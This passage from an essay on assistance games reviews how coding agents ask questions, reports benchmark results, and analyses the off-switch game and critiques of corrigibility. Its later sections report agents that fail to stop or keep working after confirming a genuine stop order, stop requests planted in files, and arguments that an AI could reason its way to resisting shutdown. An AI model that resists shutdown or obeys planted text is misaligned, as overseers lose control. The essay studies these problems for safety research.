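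Suppose the tea and coffee tins are on a shelf that a person can't reach. The only possible outcome is no drink, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An assistant that takes down both tins makes three outcomes possible (tea, coffee or nothing), which raises the person's empowerment to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The assistant doesn't need probabilities for what the person wants, or a model of how tea drinkers and coffee drinkers behave. By the same reasoning, a coding assistant might write the predictable lines and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

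This approach avoids the assumptions that have caused assistance games the most trouble, but it makes the assistant less helpful. The measure counts every outcome equally, including ones nobody would want, so someone still has to decide which outcomes matter. It also gives the assistant no reason to make the tea once both tins are on the counter. That suits a programmer who wants to stay in charge of the design, but not a customer who wants an agent to deliver a finished program.

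### Question tools and written advice

Coding agents, which read and edit a user's files and run commands, now have dedicated tools for asking the user questions. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes three attempts to build one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude could already ask questions in plain text, but the team found that answering them took too long.

The developers first let the agent attach questions to the plan it submitted for approval. This confused the agent, because an answer might contradict the plan. Next they asked it to write questions in a fixed format that the program could turn into buttons, but it often added sentences or left out options. The third version is a separate tool that the agent can use at any time. The program shows the user options and pauses the agent until the user chooses. According to Anthropic's documentation, these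 multiple-choice questions are especially common in plan mode, where the agent explores a project before changing it.

Anthropic did all this work to make questions easier to answer, which in the terms of an assistance game lowered the penalty for asking. A multiple-choice question, like any list of goals, may still omit the option the user wants.

In December 2025, OpenAI suggested that developers have its models respond to an ambiguous question by either asking one to three precise questions or giving two or three interpretations with the assumptions labelled (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* treats the choice between asking and assuming as part of a "collaboration style" for the developer to define. Lumière's slider had left a similar choice to the user.

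Later guides mostly aim to get models to ask less. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask where earlier models would have made an assumption, and may stop when the user expects it to continue. The guide gives developers sample instructions that tell the model to infer what the user wants and lean towards action. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* gives similar instructions for the next version. Much of this advice has a counterpart in the kitchen calculations.

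| Advice from OpenAI | Counterpart in an assistance game |
|---|---|
| Ask when the answer could materially change the result | An answer has value only if it changes what the assistant does |
| Make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them | A mistake that the user can spot and fix loses little |
| Stop before irreversible or destructive actions | A mistake that nobody can undo loses a lot |
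| Ask, and meanwhile continue work that doesn't depend on the answer | A question that holds nothing up has a smaller penalty |
| Prepare a finished result before asking for approval | The user can judge a concrete proposal more easily |

The fourth piece of advice can make more questions worthwhile. If the assistant boils the water while it waits for an answer, a question might lose 0.2 points instead of 1. The assistant should then keep asking until it is 98.7% sure which drink the user wants, instead of stopping at 93.3%.

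In all of this advice, the developer writes a rule in words and the model determines whether it applies. The advice doesn't involve listing possible goals or assigning each a probability. These products therefore behave as if they were uncertain about the user's goal, without calculating that uncertainty. This is the loosest of the four degrees of closeness to an assistance game.

### How people use coding agents

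Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use also covers why Claude Code stops and why people interrupt it. Claude sorted the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| Why Claude Code stops | Share | Why people interrupt it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
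| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It is slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They have had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They want to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When the agent stops to offer a choice between approaches, it is often also asking what the user wants, so up to half of its stops may concern the goal. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic thinks this suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. It's unclear from the data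 whether it is, because nobody recorded what would have happened without the questions.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They had moved from approving each step in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a wrong guess usually wasted little time. But by January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, so a wrong guess could occasionally waste much more.

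Claude Code used to ask permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. If a rejection means that going ahead would have been a mistake, the agent would be wrong about 39% of plans and 3% of single actions. By the same reasoning as in the kitchen, asking about a plan is worthwhile if a mistake would be more than about 2.6 times as bad as the interruption. For a single action, the mistake would have to be about 33 times as bad. Deleting a company's database would easily meet that condition, but many actions in a test folder would not. The 3% may be too low, because Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex.

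Anthropic had found from experience that the permission requests drew the least informative answers of the questions Claude asked. In August 2026, it began replacing them with an automated check for subscribers on most of its plans. The check lets routine actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for permission.

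### Tests with incomplete instructions

Usage data don't include the questions that an agent should have asked but didn't. Researchers can count these missed questions by deliberately removing information from tasks. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, making the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in each of four *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Each combination of model and harness attempted every version, including the original, three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

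In three of the four harnesses (the software around the model), agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. All four used the same models, so whether an assistant asks depends a good deal on the harness.

The agents got no reply to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions. The table gives the percentages for complete and incomplete instructions.

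| What is missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if every question had a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| The context, such as which file to use | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| The constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents often could not finish when the goal was missing, and some of them asked. When only a constraint was missing, they completed the task about as often as with full instructions, so they rarely had a reason to stop, but they broke the unstated rule nearly every time. A score of zero is harsh, since the researchers judged agents by rules nobody had told them. But real users also leave out rules, and someone who sees a finished task may not notice that the agent read a file it should have left alone.

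Agents do much better when their instructions tell them to ask questions and someone answers. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 software projects on real freelance jobs from the website Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then wrote the software without further help. The table shows how often two models delivered software that passed every test.

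| Model | No questions | Questions to the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed more than half of the gap between an incomplete request and a complete one. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, with 67%. The timing was also realistic, since in the original conversations where clients added requirements after the initial request, an average of 69% of the additions came in the first quarter.

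But the simulated client was more helpful than most real ones. It had access to every requirement, and a second model checked each reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it. Scores were also low when the agent asked no questions partly because automated tests need exact details, such as how to start the program, that a human customer might not care about. Li and colleagues did not penalise unnecessary questions. HiL-Bench, a test described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), penalises both asking too much and failing to ask when necessary.

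### Users who do not know the answer

Questions help only if the user can answer them. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents with simulated users who did not know everything their task required. In one example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through already, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

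The researchers built 64 such tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project itself. They gave agents either the full requirements or an instruction based on the user's partial understanding. On the first attempt, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64% to 11%. The user then reported any visible problem, such as a customer's complaint about a double charge, and the agent could try again. After four attempts, the best model's success rate was 62.5%, compared with 81% on its first attempt with the full requirements.

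Writing a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested, because the agents often stopped exploring too early and planned only part of the job. In 21 of 100 failed runs the researchers examined, the agent ran a check whose output showed the problem and then did not fix it.

Every task in this test had a hidden requirement by design, so the scores do not show how often real requests leave one out. In 56 of 100 real sessions examined separately, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred from the project about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

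These users also pose a problem for the standard assistance game, which assumes that the person knows the goal and sees the whole state of the world. The shop owner does know the goal in one sense, since they would never want to charge anyone twice, but they are missing a fact about the payment system. A partially observable assistance game can represent this, but the builder would need a model of a person who asks for the wrong thing because of a false belief. An assistant with a simpler model would take the request for a retry as strong evidence that the owner needs one.

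### Too hard, or not needed

Perhaps assistance games were too hard to apply, so companies used what worked. Or perhaps quick questions and easy corrections solved most of the problem, and a formal model would have added little.

The timing supports the first reading up to about 2022. Nobody could write down the possible goals of a general assistant or predict what people with each goal would say, and the solvers could handle only small problems. RLHF avoided these problems because it required only pairs of replies and people to choose between them.

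The second reading better explains why companies did not return to the idea once language models could propose goals and simulate users. In the kitchen example, the assistant did better to make tea at once if the person could swap a wrong drink, and to ask if they couldn't. A one-line rule, to act on a guess when a mistake is reversible and ask when it isn't, picks the better action in both cases. The rule sometimes picks the worse action. For example, if the assistant is 97% sure of an order that it can't change, asking is worth 9 points and acting is worth 9.55. But a loss of 0.55 points is small compared with the work of building a human model and a solver.

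Mistakes in conversation are unusually easy to correct. A user can reject a paragraph in seconds, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Half of Claude Code's turns also last under a minute, so acting first and accepting corrections is often a sensible policy. Correction was never this easy with robot arms and telephone lines, so the second reading does not explain why assistance games failed to spread there.

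This explanation is also incomplete for the newest agents. Correction works only when the user sees the mistake in time, and the agents in *AM-Bench* finished their tasks while breaking rules that nobody had mentioned. During a 45-minute run, an early wrong guess can affect all the later work. In both cases, a good estimate of what the user would object to could be much more useful than in a short chat.

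None of these tests included an agent that calculates the value of a question, as REVOIR does, so they do not show that a formal method would do better. Such a method might fail in the same way, because REVOIR assigns a low value to questions about anything missing from its list of intents.

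## Whether the safety benefit survives in a real system

AI safety researchers took up assistance games mainly because they wanted an assistant that would let people stop it, rather than one that asked better questions. An agent with a fixed goal, such as making coffee, has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. An assistant that is unsure of the goal could treat a person's attempt to turn it off as evidence that it has misjudged what the person wants. If this works outside a toy model, it is a reason to build an assistance game even where a simpler product handles requests just as well.

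### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question to a single decision. A robot can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot and the person want the same outcome, but only the person knows what the action is worth.

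Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who never makes mistakes will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for that person's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The paper proves that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result.

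Real people sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. If they do either at rate e, then

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident.

| Belief that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
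| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In this example, the robot should wait for a person only if that person is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess would be. That can be the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and nobody would want that car to offer the toddler an off switch.

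The limit also depends on the stakes. If the bad result is −100 instead of −10, a robot that is 99% confident should wait for anyone who errs less than about 9% of the time. The limit can be much lower when bad results are only slightly bad, because a veto then can't save much. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that might book a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so the assistant should book without asking if the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time.

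Neth also separates deferring from learning. An assistant can listen to an objection and still go ahead. At a belief of 0.9, with a person who errs 20% of the time, an objection lowers the belief to

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

and the action is still worth taking. The assistant has updated correctly on the word "stop" and carries on.

A designer might try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

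### A sign error in the reward

The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) looks at what happens when a programmer gets a sign wrong. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. If the robot's code has a plus instead of the minus, which has a 10% chance of happening, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person says.

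In 5% of games the error coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the person plays. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it treats the formula that contains θ as certain. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure.

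The result changes if the robot shuts down automatically on command. The person can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. This strategy yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the protection disappears if the faulty robot can reach the same result by a route where the command doesn't work.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down is no better. If the reward is large, a robot that is working properly will also shut itself down. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expected to earn by continuing, even a tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to make the robot avoid it.

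*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) replies that any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. *Corrigibility* here means willingness to accept correction. Freedman and Gleave examined milder changes to the game and found that several also break the guarantee.

In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 1. It proposes a, and the person tells it to shut down. With 99 rounds left, the robot does better by staying on and proposing b. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", fixes this because the person can then reject a without ending the game. An order to shut down now means that no other action is worth trying either.

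If a robot is penalized for each question, it will sometimes act without asking, though it may still stop when told to. Freedman and Gleave prefer this to a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. Their imperfect robots mostly paused or became cautious, and were unlikely to carry out a proposal the person had just rejected. Carey's faulty robot does carry it out, so designers can't rely on this more graceful kind of failure when the reward formula itself is wrong.

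### An assistant that has finished learning

An AI's uncertainty about its goal also runs out. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers three goals possible and is pursuing the first. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that the right goal must be one of the other two. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 4 whichever is right, while shutting down and leaving people to themselves would score 6. The AI should then accept shutdown. But if it could avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right and pursue it with all its skill, it might score 10, which gives it a reason to resist.

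An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noticed this gap. The switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal in their game, and they warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those, and then decide what to do.

Making the goal impossible to learn doesn't solve the problem. Arbital points out that the AI defers because it expects people's behaviour to reflect the true goal, and if their behaviour does reflect the goal, the AI can learn the goal by watching them.

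Rohin Shah replies that a well-specified assistant would be right by the time it stopped deferring. People distrust a machine with a fixed goal because they expect the goal to be wrong, but this assistant would stop deferring only after gathering evidence about what people want. With so much at stake, it would also have good reason to gather evidence for a long time. Shah compares the assistant to parents who care about their toddler and so don't grant the wish when the toddler, in a rage, wishes them dead.

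The reply depends heavily on "well-specified". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would sincerely ask about colour and learn from the answers, but it could not learn from any answer that people don't want the paperclips. The kitchen assistant whose list of drinks had no cocoa has the same problem. Hadfield-Menell proved a related result for a robot that takes orders. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot keeps choosing worse actions some of the time, however long it learns.

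The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Arbital accepts that an AI certain to learn the right values would not need an off switch, and Shah accepts that nobody knows how to specify such an AI. An assistant uses its list of possible goals and its model of the human to resolve its uncertainty about the goal, so that uncertainty can't make up for errors in either one.

### How much error the method can absorb

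Shah worries that the safety margins may be very narrow. A slightly wrong human model could produce a slightly wrong goal, and a very powerful system pursuing that goal might still do enormous harm. Shah isn't sure it would, because people give so much evidence that they don't want to be murdered that a model would have to be badly wrong to miss it. Skalse and Abate's results on small modelling errors support the worry, but Hong and colleagues' results are more reassuring about narrow tasks.

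The block-building game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that a margin can end abruptly. The robot that expected no teaching started with a probability of 0.2 that the person wanted shape A, and a person who did want A could not get it. If that probability had started just above one third, a single block at the side would have been enough to make the robot favor A.

A narrow margin matters mainly in systems that can do something irreversible before anyone objects, which are also the systems the safety argument was meant for.

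### When each side knows something the other does not

Even with a correct model and a person who makes no mistakes, an assistant may not defer if each side lacks some information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following.

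| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person on version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from running the code and says no, while a person on version 2.0 expects 2 and says yes. The average payoff across the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair can raise this to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest average possible, if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has the other kind. Under this best policy, the assistant acts without asking a perfectly rational person half the time.

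The assistant could fix this with one short message telling the person which code it has. The person could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. When it can't, better communication may make it wait less. They construct games in which allowing one more message takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. In another variant, showing the person the full version number instead of only its first digit also makes the assistant wait less often.

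Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the person in these games can be a problem even though it raises the reward that both sides share, because a reward function may not capture everything the person wants. People who pushed back against helpful robot arms cared about who was in control, which a score for reaching the cup doesn't measure. The model also assumes a single round, free feedback and no human error. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice, as do Emmons and colleagues in their proofs about hiding information.

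### What an approximate belief guarantees

The off-switch result closely resembles the standard result that extra information never hurts a single decision-maker. Neth points out that the standard result holds only if the decision-maker is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and that exact updating is computationally intractable in general. No product computes its beliefs exactly, and any chance of updating wrongly creates some situation in which the assistant does better to refuse the information. The off-switch result is therefore not strictly guaranteed for an assistant with approximate beliefs.

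The practical loss may still be small. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident in actions that are good only 70% of the time, and the person errs 20% of the time. The assistant acts without waiting, which is really worth 4, although waiting would have been worth 5. Rounding a high belief up to certainty is more serious, because the assistant then has no reason to wait for anyone who might be wrong. REVOIR would round up in this way whenever it gave every intent but one a score of zero.

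### Testing whether an assistant stops

Since the proof doesn't carry over to a real system, a builder has to measure whether the safety benefit survives. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) insert a request to stop into a recording of an agent at work and see what a model does next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and real sessions with developers. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

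Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The table shows the set with the most failures, Terminal-Bench 2. For the last column, the researchers hid a stop request in a file or query result that the agent read during its work. The agent should ignore such a request.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Obeyed a planted request |
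|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In the off-switch game, the robot always knows who is at the switch, so it never has to check who sent a stop request. Without a way to check, most of the models that stopped readily for the operator also stopped for a stranger's text in a file. The signature check removed most of the refusals but not all. In the real developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents wrote that they wanted to finish the task first. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry.

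An assistant that defers only out of uncertainty should become less willing to stop as it learns what the task requires. On one benchmark, failures to stop rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% near the end, but on Terminal-Bench 2 they peaked in the middle and then fell. These agents don't calculate probabilities over goals, so the results are weak evidence for or against the theory. To test an actual assistance game, a builder would also need to vary the assistant's confidence and the person's reliability, and in some runs leave the true goal out of the set the assistant considers.

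Testing also can't establish that failures never happen. Four models had no failures in 3,000 tests each on the real developer sessions. If those tests were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. But the tests came from only 50 sessions, so the true rate could be higher than that.

### A plain rule to stop

Carey's results suggest a simpler design, in which a small, separately checked piece of code shuts the system down on command, whatever the rest of the system has calculated. The drawback is that the system also shuts down when the command is a mistake. For the assistant with a belief of 0.9 and the person who errs 20% of the time, acting is worth 8 and obeying is worth 7 if the belief is right, so always obeying loses 1 point per decision.

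Now suppose the belief comes from a programming error and the action is always worth −10. Acting loses 10 points, while obeying loses only 2 on average, because the person catches the problem four times in five. The rule therefore saves 8 points, which makes it worthwhile if more than one decision in nine has such a fault. If a faulty action would lose 1,000 points, the rule is worthwhile even if only about one decision in 800 is faulty. It is therefore well worth having in an agent that can delete a company's database, but not in one that chooses drinks.

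The rule has to be enforced outside the model to work. Some agents in *ShutdownMod* carried on despite explicit instructions about stopping. A program that ends the agent's process doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, as long as the agent can't bypass it. The builder also has to decide when the rule applies, since a car shouldn't stop dead on a motorway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires agents to accept shutdown requests only in specified circumstances.

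Other proposals try to make the agent willing to stop without relying on doubt about its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent has no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. Benavoli and colleagues keep the assistance game but add the shutdown instruction to what the person communicates. They require preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task, so a robot can't dismiss the instruction just because it is sure about the task.

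A company that mainly wants its product to stop on command can therefore get most of that protection without a list of goals, a human model or a solver. This weakens what was once the best argument for the extra work. But a stop command, like any other correction, helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.
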